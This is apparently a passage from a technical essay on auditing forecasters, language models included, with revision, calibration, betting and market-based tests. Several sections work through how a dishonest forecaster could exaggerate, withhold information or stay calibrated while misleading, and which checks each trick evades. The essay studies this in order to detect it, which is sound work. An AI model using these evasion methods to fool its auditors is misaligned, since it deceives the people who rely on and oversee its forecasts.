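The value of 2p − 1 is fixed today, and an honest forecaster expects p′ to equal p on average, so the right-hand side averages zero. Adding up the days gives the result for a longer period. No uncertainty remains after resolution, so the expected movement over a question's whole life is p(1 − p), where p is the first forecast, however the news arrives.

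Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with someone who watches two tosses of a fair coin and forecasts the chance of two heads.

| Tosses | Forecasts | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25%, 50%, 100% | 0.3125 |
| Heads, tails | 25%, 50%, 0% | 0.3125 |
| Tails, heads | 25%, 0%, 0% | 0.0625 |
| Tails, tails | 25%, 0%, 0% | 0.0625 |
| **Average** | | **0.1875** |

The initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, which is also 0.1875.

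Foster and Stine reach the same result from Nordhaus's property. The revisions on a question add up to the difference between the outcome and the first forecast, which has a variance of p(1 − p). Because honest revisions are uncorrelated, their expected squares add up to that variance. Foster and Stine also show that the movement so far plus the remaining uncertainty is a martingale, so an auditor can run the check on any day by comparing this sum with the initial uncertainty. After the first coin toss, movement is 0.0625 and the remaining uncertainty averages 0.125, which add up to the initial 0.1875.

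Suppose the forecaster reports 60%, drops to an honest 30% and then sees the outcome. The drop adds 0.3² = 0.09 to movement. The final revision, to 100% or 0%, adds an expected 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. Expected movement is 0.30, which exceeds the initial uncertainty of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 by 0.06. All of this excess comes from the drop, which adds 0.09 to movement but reduces uncertainty by only 0.03, from 0.24 to 0.21. The auditor can include the drop in the test as soon as it happens.

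Revisions on a single question rarely prove anything about a forecaster. Denain and Steinhardt show that honest forecasts have less than a one-in-a-million chance of crossing between 20% and 80% ten times, but few forecasters are that erratic. For a question that starts at 50%, Augenblick and Rabin prove that an honest forecaster's total movement has at most a 5% chance of exceeding 2.07, and they estimate that the true 5% threshold is about 1.31. Reaching 1.31 takes four swings between 20% and 80%. Low movement on one question isn't evidence of a problem, because honest forecasts can approach certainty in tiny steps.

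Auditors need to average over many revisions. Augenblick and Rabin recommend using their test only on datasets with a total movement of at least 3. They also report the ratio of movement to the fall in uncertainty. A ratio of 1.2 means 20% too much movement.

### What each check misses

If a forecaster reports q while believing p and then corrects the forecast in one step, the excess movement is (2q − 1)(q − p). This is zero when q is 50%, whatever the forecaster believes. It is negative when q is between p and 50%, so excessive caution on some questions can cancel out exaggeration on others. The table shows four ways to mislead and then return to an honest forecast of 30%.

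| Reports | Movement | Fall in uncertainty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 30% | 0.090 | 0.030 | +0.060 |
| 60%, then three points lower each day to 30% | 0.009 | 0.030 | −0.021 |
| 60%, 50%, 40%, 30% | 0.030 | 0.030 | **0** |
| 50%, 30% | 0.040 | 0.040 | **0** |

A false 50% passes the movement test, and so does a false 60% that comes down in three equal steps. If the forecaster misreported in the same direction on many questions, the average revision would reveal both, at −20 points for the false 50% and −30 for the false 60%. The three equal steps would also fail the correlation check. However, a forecaster who only withholds information passes every check, because the forecasts are still rational for someone who knows less.

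Augenblick and Rabin compared the checks in simulations where forecasters saw a series of equally informative signals. The table shows how often each check detected a fault at the 5% significance level in datasets of 100 questions.

| Fault | Average revision | Correlation | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underreacts to news | 8% | 14% | **63%** |
| Overreacts to news | 3% | 14% | **62%** |
| Gives earlier evidence too little weight | 3% | 24% | **70%** |
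| Gives existing beliefs too much weight | 10% | 87% | **100%** |
| Starts at 60% instead of 50%, then updates correctly | **52%** | 6% | 6% |

The percentages depend on how strong the researchers made each fault, but it makes sense that movement is the best check for errors in reasoning and the average revision is the best check for a false starting point. An auditor mainly worried about deliberate exaggeration should therefore include the average revision, even though it is crude.

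The movement test can also expose a fault that a calibration check misses. Suppose a forecaster responds correctly to the latest piece of news but forgets everything before it. Their forecasts can be calibrated at every lead time yet keep swinging without becoming any less uncertain.

### Random variation in a model's answers

Language models often give a different number when asked the same question again. Suppose a developer queries a model every day for 90 days, and each answer has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Each revision includes the errors from two days, so noise adds 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 to its expected square. Over 90 days, noise alone adds about 0.45 to the expected movement, which never exceeds 0.25 for honest forecasts.

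Noise of this kind matters less for shorter series. In one of Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, errors of about 5 points at a forecast of 50% raised the ratio only to 1.08. That series had 20 periods, and the forecasts soon came close to certainty, where errors have to be small. The figure of 0.45 is based on a model that stays well away from 0% and 100% for all 90 days.

The most direct remedy is to query the model several times a day and average the answers. With ten independent answers a day, noise adds only 0.045 to the movement. The auditor can also compare weekly rather than daily forecasts, which reduces the added movement to about 0.06, because the identity holds for any schedule. But the auditor shouldn't average a forecast with those from earlier days, because this would also smooth the forecasts, which is the fault Nordhaus's check is meant to detect.

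The auditor can also measure the noise and subtract it. The auditor repeats the same query on the same day with the same news, calculates the variance of the answers, and deducts twice that variance from the measured movement for each revision. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which applies the movement test to language-model agents, explains that only movement needs this correction, because noise lowers measured uncertainty by the same amount at the start and end and so cancels out of the change in uncertainty.

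The auditor can avoid estimating the noise by running the model twice a day and using one run for the term 2p − 1 and the other for the revision p − p′. If the two runs' errors are independent, the product of those errors averages zero.

Noise also affects the correlation check, because an answer that is too high by chance is usually followed by a lower one. This makes successive revisions negatively correlated and can hide smoothing. Noise affects the average revision least, because random errors cancel out over many questions.

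A corrected result describes the model's underlying forecast, but a user who asks once gets a forecast that includes the full error. Errors of 5 percentage points add 0.0025 to the expected Brier score. Results are therefore worth reporting both with and without the correction.

### Forecasts of a whole distribution

Some forecasts give a whole distribution, such as a probability for every possible inflation rate. The auditor could pick one threshold, such as 4.0%, and apply the earlier checks to the chance that inflation will exceed it. Wilkinson and Ferro published a test in June 2026 that uses the entire distribution. It has four steps:

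1. Draw a random value from the forecaster's next distribution.
2. Find its percentile in the present distribution, meaning the probability that the present distribution gives to lower values.
3. Do this for every pair of successive forecasts, and use the real outcome for the last forecast once it is available.
4. Test whether the percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and are independent of each other.

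The test works because an honest distribution today is the average of the distributions the forecaster might report tomorrow. A random draw from tomorrow's distribution therefore behaves like a draw from today's. A tenth of these draws should land in each tenth of today's distribution.

Wilkinson and Ferro give an example that Nordhaus's check misses. A quantity is the sum of independent daily shocks with a standard deviation of 1. The forecaster sees each shock as it happens but mistakenly believes their standard deviation is 2. The mean of the forecaster's distribution is always right, and revisions to it are uncorrelated and average zero. But the distribution is too wide, so too many of the percentiles fall near the middle. When two shocks remain, only about 4% of the percentiles lie outside the central 90%, instead of the expected 10%. When ten shocks remain, the figure is about 9%, so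 the test would need a lot of data to detect the fault that early.

A simpler check would be enough for this forecaster. Augenblick and Rabin show that when someone forecasts a quantity rationally, the expected squared movement of the mean equals the expected fall in the variance. Here the squared movement averages 1 a day, while the reported variance falls by 4 a day. Wilkinson and Ferro's test is more general because it can also detect errors in a distribution's shape that leave the mean and variance consistent. If the forecaster reports only a best guess, neither we nor anyone else can check for excess movement, because any series of best guesses, however erratic, could be rational under some distribution, as Augenblick and Rabin prove.

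Wilkinson and Ferro also construct three forecasts in which each neighbouring pair passes their test even though the first is inconsistent with the third, so an auditor should also compare forecasts that are further apart. More seriously, they point out that if someone presented perfectly consistent forecasts of one quantity as forecasts of another, only the comparison with the final outcome would reveal the problem. The other revision checks have the same weakness, since they test whether forecasts are consistent with each other, not whether they are right.

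### People, an algorithm and a betting market

Augenblick and Rabin applied their movement test to three large datasets.

| Forecasts | Size | Movement divided by fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, 2011–2014 | 3,408 people, 291 events | 1.20 |
| FanGraphs, a website that forecasts baseball games as they are played | 11,753 games | 0.931 |
| Betfair, a betting market, during sports matches | 286,257 events | 1.046 |

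The volunteers' forecasts moved 20% more than they should have, counting a final revision to the outcome. An auditor checking the forecasts while the questions were open would not have that revision, and without it the excess rises to 32%. Careless data entry is an unlikely explanation, because random errors would need a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points at a forecast of 50% to account for the excess. Excess movement also seems to be a lasting trait. Among volunteers who made an above-average number of forecasts, excess movement in the first half of a year had a correlation of 0.71 with excess movement in the second half, so an auditor could learn something useful about a forecaster from earlier questions.

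The baseball algorithm's forecasts moved about 7% too little. It estimates a team's chances from past games that reached a similar situation. Augenblick and Rabin suggest that the relationship between situations and results may have changed since those games, or that the algorithm may use information at one moment but not the next. For example, it might factor in a 2–0 lead but no longer use that information once the score is 2–1. They note that such an algorithm can still be well calibrated.

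The betting market came closest to the ideal, and its ratio fell to 1.012 when the researchers left out very small trades. But prices moved too much early in matches and too little later, and these errors offset each other in the average. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found a related pattern in an experiment and in betting and financial markets, where people overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence. A question that stays open for months probably brings weak news on most days and strong news on a few. An auditor should therefore calculate the ratio separately for different stages of a question, and for minor and major news, instead of relying on a total close to 1.

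### Evidence from language models

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models' opinions drift predictably while they reason. The researchers gave six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, opinions from a Reddit debating forum, and decisions on whether a conference should accept a paper. A second model rated, from 0 to 1, the belief expressed at each step of the reasoning. The Martingale Score is the slope from regressing each change in the rating on the rating before it. It is zero for a rational reasoner and positive if high ratings tend to rise further and low ones to fall further, which the researchers call belief entrenchment.

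Of the 54 combinations of model, topic and prompt tested with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, 51 had a positive score. The average score was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for the conference papers and 0.103 for the Reddit opinions. A score of 0.037 means beliefs of 20% and 80% move about 2 points further apart at each step. In forecasting, a score near zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%, and a score of 0.04 corresponded to a slightly worse one. When two copies of a model debated each other instead, none of the 18 forecasting results differed significantly from zero.

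A positive Martingale Score generally corresponds to too little movement, since entrenched beliefs become more certain without the back-and-forth that real evidence should bring. Random errors in the ratings can't easily explain the result, because they would push the slope below zero. But the ratings could mislead if a model leans strongly towards Yes from the start and its text shows this only gradually, because the second model would then record a rise in confidence that didn't happen. The experiment also covered single stretches of reasoning without new outside evidence, so it doesn't show how a model's forecasts change from one week to the next. He and colleagues suggest using the score as a training objective, but a model could get a perfect zero by never revising its forecast.

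In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) made 1,613 pairs of Metaculus questions and news articles, and asked six small open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, for a forecast before and after seeing the article. They then compared the change with the change in the Metaculus crowd's forecast. The best model agreed with the crowd on whether the forecast should go up, go down or stay the same in 35% of cases, about what random guessing would achieve. When they asked for the direction without a probability, the best model agreed in 49% of cases. Giving the models all the earlier articles as well made the larger ones worse.

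Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models respond too weakly to new evidence, but the models gave their forecasts on a scale from 1 to 10, so the smallest change they could make was about ten points. The researchers counted even a tiny change in the crowd's forecast as a move up or down. A model that saw a reason to move by two points therefore had to either overreact or leave its forecast unchanged, and leaving it unchanged counted as an error. The crowd is also an imperfect standard because people overreact to weak news. The models were far smaller than today's leading ones, so the results are weak evidence of how those respond.

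*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) tracks the probabilities of two trained agents as they research a question. Across 408 questions from three benchmarks, the forecasts generally improved from the first recorded probability to the last. But one agent's average Brier score hardly changed over the last quarter of the research. The expected Brier score of an honest forecast is its uncertainty, so honest forecasts should improve by as much as they move. If that agent's forecasts were still moving a lot then, most of the movement was noise.

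### Consistency across related questions

The revision checks need at least two forecasts of the same question at different times. An auditor who can put any question to a forecaster can also compare answers given on the same day, since probabilities have to obey certain rules:

- The chances of an event and of its opposite add up to 100%.
- An event can't be more likely to happen by June than by December.
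- The chance that two events both happen is the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second if the first happens.
- Today's forecast equals the average of the forecasts that the forecaster would make after each possible piece of news, weighted by the chance of that news.

The last rule is the martingale property again, but here the auditor asks about the revisions before they happen.

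If a model's answers break one of these rules, at least one answer is wrong, and the auditor can calculate the minimum amount by which this worsens the model's score. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that a bill will pass and a 55% chance that it won't. Lowering both forecasts by 7.5 points would improve the sum of their Brier scores by 0.011 whether the bill passes or not. A single pair of answers is enough to establish this kind of error, whereas the revision checks need many questions.

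The auditor should ask the questions in separate conversations, or the model can make its answers consistent with each other. If each answer has an independent error of 5 percentage points, the sum of two answers has an error of about 7, so a total of 107% may be due to chance. Averaging several answers to each question would show whether the excess is real.

A dishonest forecaster can keep their answers consistent only by lying about more questions. Suppose the forecaster who believes 30% reports 60% before an inspection. The auditor asks for the chance of a warning, and for the forecasts they would make after a warning and after a clean result. To make these answers fit the false 60%, the forecaster has to misstate at least one of them. If they overstate the chance of a warning, giving 56% instead of 38%, they face an expected Brier penalty of 0.18², or about 0.03. That answer is scored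 as soon as the inspection is over, even if the main question stays open for years. If they misstate the later forecasts instead, they have to either keep lying after the inspection or contradict what they told the auditor.

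## Checking calibration at each lead time, and what it misses

A forecaster who reports 60% from the first day to the last makes no revisions, so an auditor can test them only by comparing their reports with the eventual outcomes. Making this comparison separately at each lead time can also expose a forecaster who misled people early on and was honest at the end.

### Sorting forecasts by lead time

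The auditor takes the forecast that stood on each question at a few fixed lead times, such as 90, 30 and 7 days. At each lead time, they group the forecasts by probability and calculate how often the answer was Yes in each group. Suppose a forecaster believes 30% on many 100-day questions but reports 60% for the first 90 days. About 30% of those questions will resolve Yes, so the 60% reports at 90 and 30 days will be too high. The 30% reports at seven days will match the outcomes, so an audit of the last forecasts alone would miss the earlier misreporting.

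Combining the lead times can hide errors. Suppose forecasts of 60% come true 40% of the time at 90 days and 80% at seven days. With equal numbers of each, 60% come true overall, and the forecaster looks perfectly calibrated.

Calibration changes with lead time, but not in the same way for every kind of forecast, so users can't correct them all by the same amount. *Verification of the NOAA Space Weather Prediction Center solar flare forecast (1998-2024)* (2025) compares the US government's forecasts of solar flares at 24, 48 and 72 hours. Forecasts of medium-sized flares were fairly well calibrated a day ahead. Those for the largest flares were too high at all three lead times, and their calibration worsened faster as the lead time grew. In betting markets, *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) finds that prices long before resolution are too close to 50%. Even a week before resolution, a price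 of 70 cents on a political question corresponded to a chance of about 83%. But in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026), prices on US sports matches were well calibrated in the middle of a contract's life and less well calibrated near the end.

On questions that resolve early, the auditor should count lead time back from the scheduled close. Counting back from the actual resolution can make an honest forecaster seem miscalibrated. In the two-period example where an honest forecast starts at 40%, the only 40% forecasts made one period before resolution are on questions where the event happened in period 1, so all of them come true. The 40% forecasts made two periods before resolution come true only 25% of the time.

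### One question gives one outcome

A forecaster who reports 60% every day for 90 days makes 90 forecasts, but the question has only one outcome. If the answer is No, an auditor might mistakenly count 90 separate failures. This would make the forecaster look badly calibrated, even though questions correctly forecast at 60% still resolve No four times in ten.

The auditor should therefore use one forecast per question at each lead time. To combine lead times, they should average within each question first and base the margin of error on the number of questions. They can also estimate the margin by repeatedly drawing random samples of whole questions. *Six-hourly Probabilistic Precipitation Forecasts Created From Hourly Probabilities* (2026) uses this method for rain forecasts, resampling whole days to keep each day's forecasts together.

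The outcomes of different questions can also share a cause. If the outcomes of 50 questions about the same election have a pairwise correlation of 0.2, they give the auditor about as much information as 50/(1 + 49 × 0.2), or roughly five, independent questions.

### How many questions an audit needs

Suppose the auditor has a reference forecast that they trust, perhaps from an experienced team, and wants to show that it beats the forecaster's reports. Let q be the report, p the reference and o the outcome. On one question, the report's Brier score exceeds the reference's by

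(q − o)² − (p − o)² = (q − p)(q + p − 2o).

If p is the true chance, this difference averages (q − p)², the usual penalty. Only o varies, so the variance is 4(q − p)²p(1 − p). Lai, Gross and Shen (2011), in *Evaluating Probability Forecasts*, prove that the average difference over many forecasts is approximately normal, with a variance of this form, even if the forecasts depend on earlier outcomes. The expected difference equals z standard errors when the number of questions is

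n = 4z²p(1 − p)/(q − p)².

The table uses two standard errors, the conventional threshold.

| What the forecaster reports | Average difference per question | Standard deviation | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% where the reference says 30% | 0.09 | 0.275 | **38** |
| 40% where the reference says 30% | 0.01 | 0.092 | **336** |
| 60% instead of 30% on one question in 50, and the reference's 30% on the rest | 0.0018 | 0.041 | **about 2,060** |

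Detecting an exaggeration one-third as large takes nine times as many questions. With these numbers of questions, the auditor has only about an even chance of detecting the exaggeration, because the measured difference falls below its expected value half the time. Raising that chance to 80% takes about twice as many questions.

These numbers don't depend on how many days the exaggeration lasts. If the forecaster reports 60% for 90 of 100 days, a time-averaged score multiplies both the expected difference and its standard deviation by 0.9, so the auditor still needs 38 questions.

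In the last row, only about 41 of the 2,060 questions are falsified, nearly the same number as in the first row. The auditor needs so many questions mainly because falsified ones are rare. An imperfect reference raises the total to about 4,600 if it and the forecaster honestly differ by five points on the other questions and neither is more accurate there. Sorting the questions by the forecaster's likely motive, as in the average-revision check, can reduce the number needed.

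For the first two rows, a plain calibration check needs only about 10 and 84 questions, a quarter as many as the comparison of scores. The check tests whether the frequency of Yes differs from the reported 60%. The comparison of scores needs more questions because it tests whether the frequency is closer to 30% than to 60%, so the difference it has to detect is half as large. But the calibration check can miss exaggerations mixed in with other reports of the same probability. The auditor also has to allow for the number of groups tested. With five lead times and ten probability groups, two or three of the 50 comparisons will probably fail by chance at the 5% level.

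Lai and colleagues scored US National Weather Service rain forecasts for Queens, New York, from June 2007 to March 2009. The average Brier score was 0.125 one day ahead and 0.210 seven days ahead, and each extra day of lead time worsened it by 0.007 to 0.021. With nearly 22 months of daily forecasts, the margin of error on each of these six increases was about 0.01, and two of them could have been due to chance.

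### Short questions on the way to a distant one

An auditor would have to wait ten years to collect 38 outcomes on questions that take ten years to resolve. To get some outcomes earlier, the auditor can add questions about intermediate steps that resolve sooner. If the main question is whether a company's fusion plant will supply electricity by 2036, the auditor could also ask whether its test reactor will run by next June, whether it will get a licence by the end of 2028, and whether construction will start by 2031.

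The forecaster should answer all of these questions at the start, so that they test forecasts at lead times of six months, two years and five years. If the auditor asked each question only a month before its deadline, the results would cover only one-month forecasts. In the story about Requiem, the model's short-range forecasts were excellent but its long-range ones weren't. Poor calibration at two years is a good reason to distrust a ten-year forecast, but good calibration at two years doesn't establish that the longer forecast is honest. The auditor also needs questions about many companies or projects, because the milestones of a single project tend to be met or missed together.

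A forecaster can answer the short questions honestly and still exaggerate on the main one. Suppose they believe the licence has a 40% chance, and the plant has a 60% chance with the licence and 10% without it. The overall chance is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 30%. They could report an honest 40% for the licence but claim that the plant's chances are 90% with it and 40% without it, which makes the overall chance 60%. The licence decision provides no check on the two false numbers.

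The short question still makes the lie harder to maintain, as the inspection did in the previous section. If the forecaster returned to an honest 60% or 10% after the decision, the forecast would be 30 points below what the forecaster had said to expect. A revision check can detect that gap over many such questions.

### Information the forecaster keeps back

Suppose a forecaster knows from the first day whether the chance of Yes is 90% or 10%, and the two cases are equally common. They report 50% until ten days before the close and then report what they know. Their 50% reports are calibrated because half the questions resolve Yes, and their later reports of 90% and 10% are calibrated too.

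The revisions also look consistent with calibration. Half go up by 40 points and half go down by 40, so they average zero. Their expected square is 0.16, which equals the fall in uncertainty from 0.25 to 0.09. Wilkinson and Ferro show that forecasts can leave out any information and still be calibrated as a sequence, provided each one uses everything that went into the earlier ones. A forecaster can therefore hold back news indefinitely and stay calibrated, but can't use it in one forecast and ignore it in a later one.

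The loss appears only in the forecaster's expected Brier score, which is 0.25 during the first 90 days when it could have been 0.09. But someone who couldn't distinguish the two cases would also get 0.25, so the auditor can't tell the two forecasters apart, however many questions there are, without a comparison to a forecaster who has the missing information. If that reference forecaster correctly gives 90% or 10%, nine questions are enough by the sample-size formula.

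A forecaster can use the same method to hide exaggerations. Suppose they believe the probability of a Yes is 30% on each of 100 questions where they want people to expect a Yes, and 90% on each of another 100 where they don't care what people think. They report 60% on all of them. Of the 200 answers, 120 are Yes, so the reports are perfectly calibrated, although they mislead anyone who relies on the first 100. The average Brier score is 0.24, compared with 0.15 for honest reports.

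The auditor can catch this by sorting the questions according to what the forecaster stands to gain. Events forecast at 60% then happen 30% of the time in one group and 90% in the other. This works only if the auditor thinks of the right way to sort the questions.

### Passing a test without knowing anything

A forecaster who knows nothing about the events may still pass a calibration test. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) gives a simple example, in which a tester compares the average forecast with the overall frequency of Yes. The forecaster starts at 50%, then reports 100% whenever their average so far is below the frequency of Yes so far, and 0% whenever it is above. After 100 questions, the average forecast is within half a percentage point of the frequency, whatever the outcomes were. If the outcomes are coin tosses, this forecaster's Brier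 score is about 0.5, twice as bad as always saying 50%.

Grouping the forecasts by probability defeats this trick, but not a more sophisticated one. In *Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (2011) review a result they published in 1998. It applies to someone who forecasts the chance of rain each day and learns each outcome before making the next forecast. There is a method of choosing forecasts partly at random that will almost certainly make this person's calibration error as small as they like in the long run, whatever the sequence of wet and dry days.

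The proof treats forecasting as a game against Nature, which chooses the weather to make the forecaster look miscalibrated. If Nature has to announce its strategy, which may be random, the forecaster can calculate the probability of rain each day and report it, rounded to one of a fixed list of values. These reports will be close to calibrated. The minimax theorem implies that a forecaster who can do this well after hearing Nature's strategy can do equally well without hearing it, by choosing a suitable random strategy. The forecaster's strategy has to be random because if Nature could predict every forecast, it could make the day dry whenever the forecast was 50% or more and rainy otherwise.

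In theory, more detailed sorting doesn't remove the problem. Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra proved that a forecaster can be calibrated on every sequence even if the tester also checks subsets of days, such as those after rain. The tester can choose these subsets using any list of rules, even an infinite one.

In 2003 Sandroni extended the result beyond calibration. Suppose a test ends after a fixed number of periods, and anyone who reports the true probabilities has at least a 95% chance of passing, whatever those probabilities are. Then someone who knows nothing can also have at least a 95% chance of passing. Olszewski and Sandroni proved almost the same for tests with no fixed end, if the verdict depends only on the outcomes and forecasts so far. Requiring probabilities several periods ahead also makes no difference.

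These theorems rest on three assumptions, and relaxing any of them might make a working test possible. One is that the test must pass a truthful forecaster whatever process produces the events. A tester who can rule out some processes may do better. Stewart (2009), in *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing*, shows that a tester with prior beliefs about the process can usually distinguish informed from uninformed experts, though the test will reject informed experts in some cases. But ruling out processes doesn't always help. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) constructs a test for processes in which the order of outcomes doesn't affect their probability. An uninformed expert can't be sure of passing it, but the paper also proves that no such test exists with finite data.

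Another assumption is that the tester sees only the forecasts the expert actually makes. *A nonmanipulable test* (2009) instead requires the expert to provide a complete theory at the start, with a forecast for every possible history. Some tests of such theories can't be manipulated, but Foster and Vohra warn that these tests may take extremely long to reject an ignorant forecaster. An auditor with a frozen copy of a language model could ask it for forecasts after many invented histories, but only a tiny share of the possible ones.

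The theorems also assume that the forecaster knows the test, or at least how likely the tester is to choose each possible test. Olszewski and Sandroni prove that no single strategy reliably passes every test of this kind. An auditor therefore has good reason to keep the exact groups and lead times secret.

The theorems don't show that cheating is easy in practice. Fortnow and Vohra designed a fast test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only with an efficient way to factor large numbers. Someone who wants to look calibrated without doing any work would more likely report base rates. A forecaster who follows a random strategy to pass a test also can't choose which events to exaggerate. For an auditor, the theorems mainly show that passing a test doesn't mean the forecaster knows anything.

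### Comparing two forecasters

Proper scores don't solve this problem for a forecaster judged alone. As Foster and Vohra point out, the tester would need to know the best score anyone could achieve. Scores are much more useful for comparing two forecasters on the same questions.

Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019), in *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*, multiply together the probabilities that each forecaster gave to what actually happened. A forecaster's rank is their product divided by the sum of the two products. Suppose one says 30% and the other 60% on ten questions, and three of the answers are Yes. The ratio of the products is

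(0.3³ × 0.7⁷)/(0.6³ × 0.4⁷) = 6.3,

so the first forecaster has a rank of 6.3/7.3, or 86%. Kavaler and Smorodinsky prove that this is essentially the only comparison with three properties they consider reasonable. It ignores the forecasters' identities, it is unlikely to favour the rival of someone whose forecasts are correct, and it gives a forecaster a chance to come out ahead when something happens that they thought relatively likely. If the two sets of forecasts are different enough, it picks out an informed forecaster with high probability in a fixed time.

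The ranking doesn't show that either forecaster is right. If the chance of rain is 50% each day, someone who always says 60% will rank above someone who always says 10%, though both are wrong.

Sandroni's impossibility result also no longer holds when there is an informed rival. According to *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008), a simple test can always identify which of two experts knows the true probabilities. An ignorant forecaster can't prepare for the test because it depends on the rival's forecasts, which the forecaster doesn't know. Kavaler and Smorodinsky note one exception. The test may fail to separate the two experts if the ignorant one's forecasts happen to be close to the informed one's, though this matters little to someone who only wants good forecasts.

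A calibration check can also detect withheld information by comparing a forecaster with a rival. In *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, Feinberg and Stewart (2008) propose cross-calibration, which tests whether each expert is calibrated given the others' forecasts. For example, the forecaster who says 50% while knowing the probability is 90% or 10% could face a rival who reports those probabilities honestly. When the rival says 90%, the events that the forecaster gave 50% happen 90% of the time, so the forecaster fails and the rival passes.

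This doesn't show whether the forecaster was hiding the information or never had it. It also depends on finding a rival who knows more, such as a person, another model or a market. Two copies of the same model would be a poor choice because they might withhold the same information. Foster and Vohra also cite a result by Olszewski and Sandroni that even when none of the forecasters knows the truth, they can independently produce false forecasts that pass a test designed to find the one who does.

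### Bets that an auditor can stop at any time

An auditor of a live forecaster will probably check the results every week and raise the alarm as soon as they look bad. Ordinary significance tests aren't valid when used this way, because each check adds another chance of a false alarm. *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* (2021) reports a simulation in which this practice raised the false alarm rate from the intended 5% to as much as 15%.

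A betting test avoids the problem. *The diachronic Bayesian* (Vovk, 2023) describes a sceptic who starts with one unit of capital, bets at the odds the forecasts imply, and may never go into debt. If the forecasts are right, the sceptic can't expect to make money, so a large profit is evidence against the forecasts.

For example, the sceptic can bet against a report of 60% so that their capital halves after a Yes and grows to 1.75 times its size after a No. These multipliers are each outcome's probability under a 30% forecast divided by its probability under a 60% forecast, as in Kavaler and Smorodinsky's comparison. The bet is fair if 60% is right, because 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1.75 = 1. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that if every bet is fair, the chance of the capital ever reaching 20 times its starting value is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore check every day and reject the forecasts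 at the 5% level as soon as the capital reaches that value.

If the true chance is 30% and the forecast is 60%, the logarithm of the capital grows by an average of 0.184 per question, which equals the expected log-score penalty for that forecast. The capital reaches 20 after about 16 questions. If the forecast is 40% instead, this takes about 139 questions. An ordinary calibration check needed about 10 and 84 questions in these two cases, so being able to stop at any time requires roughly 70% more questions.

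This sceptic knew what to bet on. In *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021) instead propose using earlier outcomes to estimate how the forecasts tend to go wrong, and basing the next bet on that estimate.

Long lead times complicate the test because many questions are open at once. Suppose two reports of 60% concern the same event. If the sceptic multiplies the two results together, the capital goes from 1 to 0.25 after a Yes or 3.06 after a No. That averages 1.375 even if 60% is right, so the sceptic would profit on average from an honest forecaster. For monthly forecasts made 12 months ahead, Arnold and colleagues divide the forecasts into 12 series, each with forecasts a year apart. The sceptic multiplies results within each series and averages across the series. To be able to stop at any time, the auditor must also multiply the threshold by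 e × ln 12, which raises it from 20 to about 135.

*Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (Grob, Daniele and Ziegel, 2026) applied these tests to statistical models that forecast inflation 1 to 12 months ahead. One of the models summarises many economic series with a few common factors. An ordinary test of its one-month forecasts for the euro area over the whole period found no sign of miscalibration (p = 0.815). But the sceptic's capital, after staying near 1 for years, began to climb in late 2022 and reached about ten million. The model's forecasts were calibrated until inflation surged, and then understated the uncertainty.

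The betting test had weaknesses too. The same model's one-month forecasts for the United States were too uncertain in the 1990s and too confident in the early 2000s. The sceptic had learned to bet on the first error and lost money when it reversed, so the capital fell although the forecasts were still wrong. The test also often lost power at longer lead times. At the one-year horizon, the 175 monthly forecasts for the euro area were split into 12 series, so the sceptic had fewer than 15 forecasts to learn from in each.

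Vovk's sceptic can also bet on revisions. If the forecaster says 60%, the sceptic sells a contract for 0.60 that will pay 1 if the answer is Yes. When the forecast falls to 30%, the sceptic buys it back for 0.30 and keeps the difference. If the sceptic starts with 1 unit of capital, stakes the same share of it on each question and meets 12 such falls in a row, the sceptic has 23 units before any question has resolved. But Vovk proves that no betting strategy can guarantee a profit from revisions alone without risking a loss, because any series of forecasts could be rational for someone who receives the right outside information.

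A sceptic can profit from information the forecaster withholds only if the sceptic has it too. Suppose a forecaster says 50% on each question while knowing whether the probability is 90% or 10%. A sceptic who also knows which it is can expect to reach 20 units after about eight questions, but one who knows only what the forecaster has reported can't expect to gain anything.

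## Scoring against a market price before the outcome is known

To catch a forecaster who withholds information, an auditor needs help from someone else who has it. A prediction market gives such people a reason to reveal what they know. Its traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a contract's price serves as a running estimate of the event's probability. An organiser can let an AI forecaster trade in the market and use its profit as its score, or keep it out of the market and compare its forecasts with the price.

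### How a market scoring rule pays traders

The economist Robin Hanson turned proper scoring rules into a kind of market, called a market scoring rule, in which traders take turns changing a shared probability. Once the outcome is known, each trader receives the score of the probability they set and pays the score of the one they replaced (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2009, *Gaming Prediction Markets*).

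The most popular version uses the log score multiplied by a constant b, which sets the market's depth. (In earlier sections, b stood for a forecaster's outside gain.) A trader who moves the price from r to q receives b ln(q/r) if the event happens and b ln((1 − q)/(1 − r)) if it doesn't. Suppose the price is 50% and a trader believes the chance is 80%. Moving the price to 80% earns her 0.47b if the event happens and costs her 0.92b if it doesn't, so she expects to make

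0.8 × 0.47b − 0.2 × 0.92b = 0.19b.

This is b times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between her belief and the old price. A trader who trades only once does best by moving the price exactly to their belief, because the score subtracted for the old price doesn't depend on their report.

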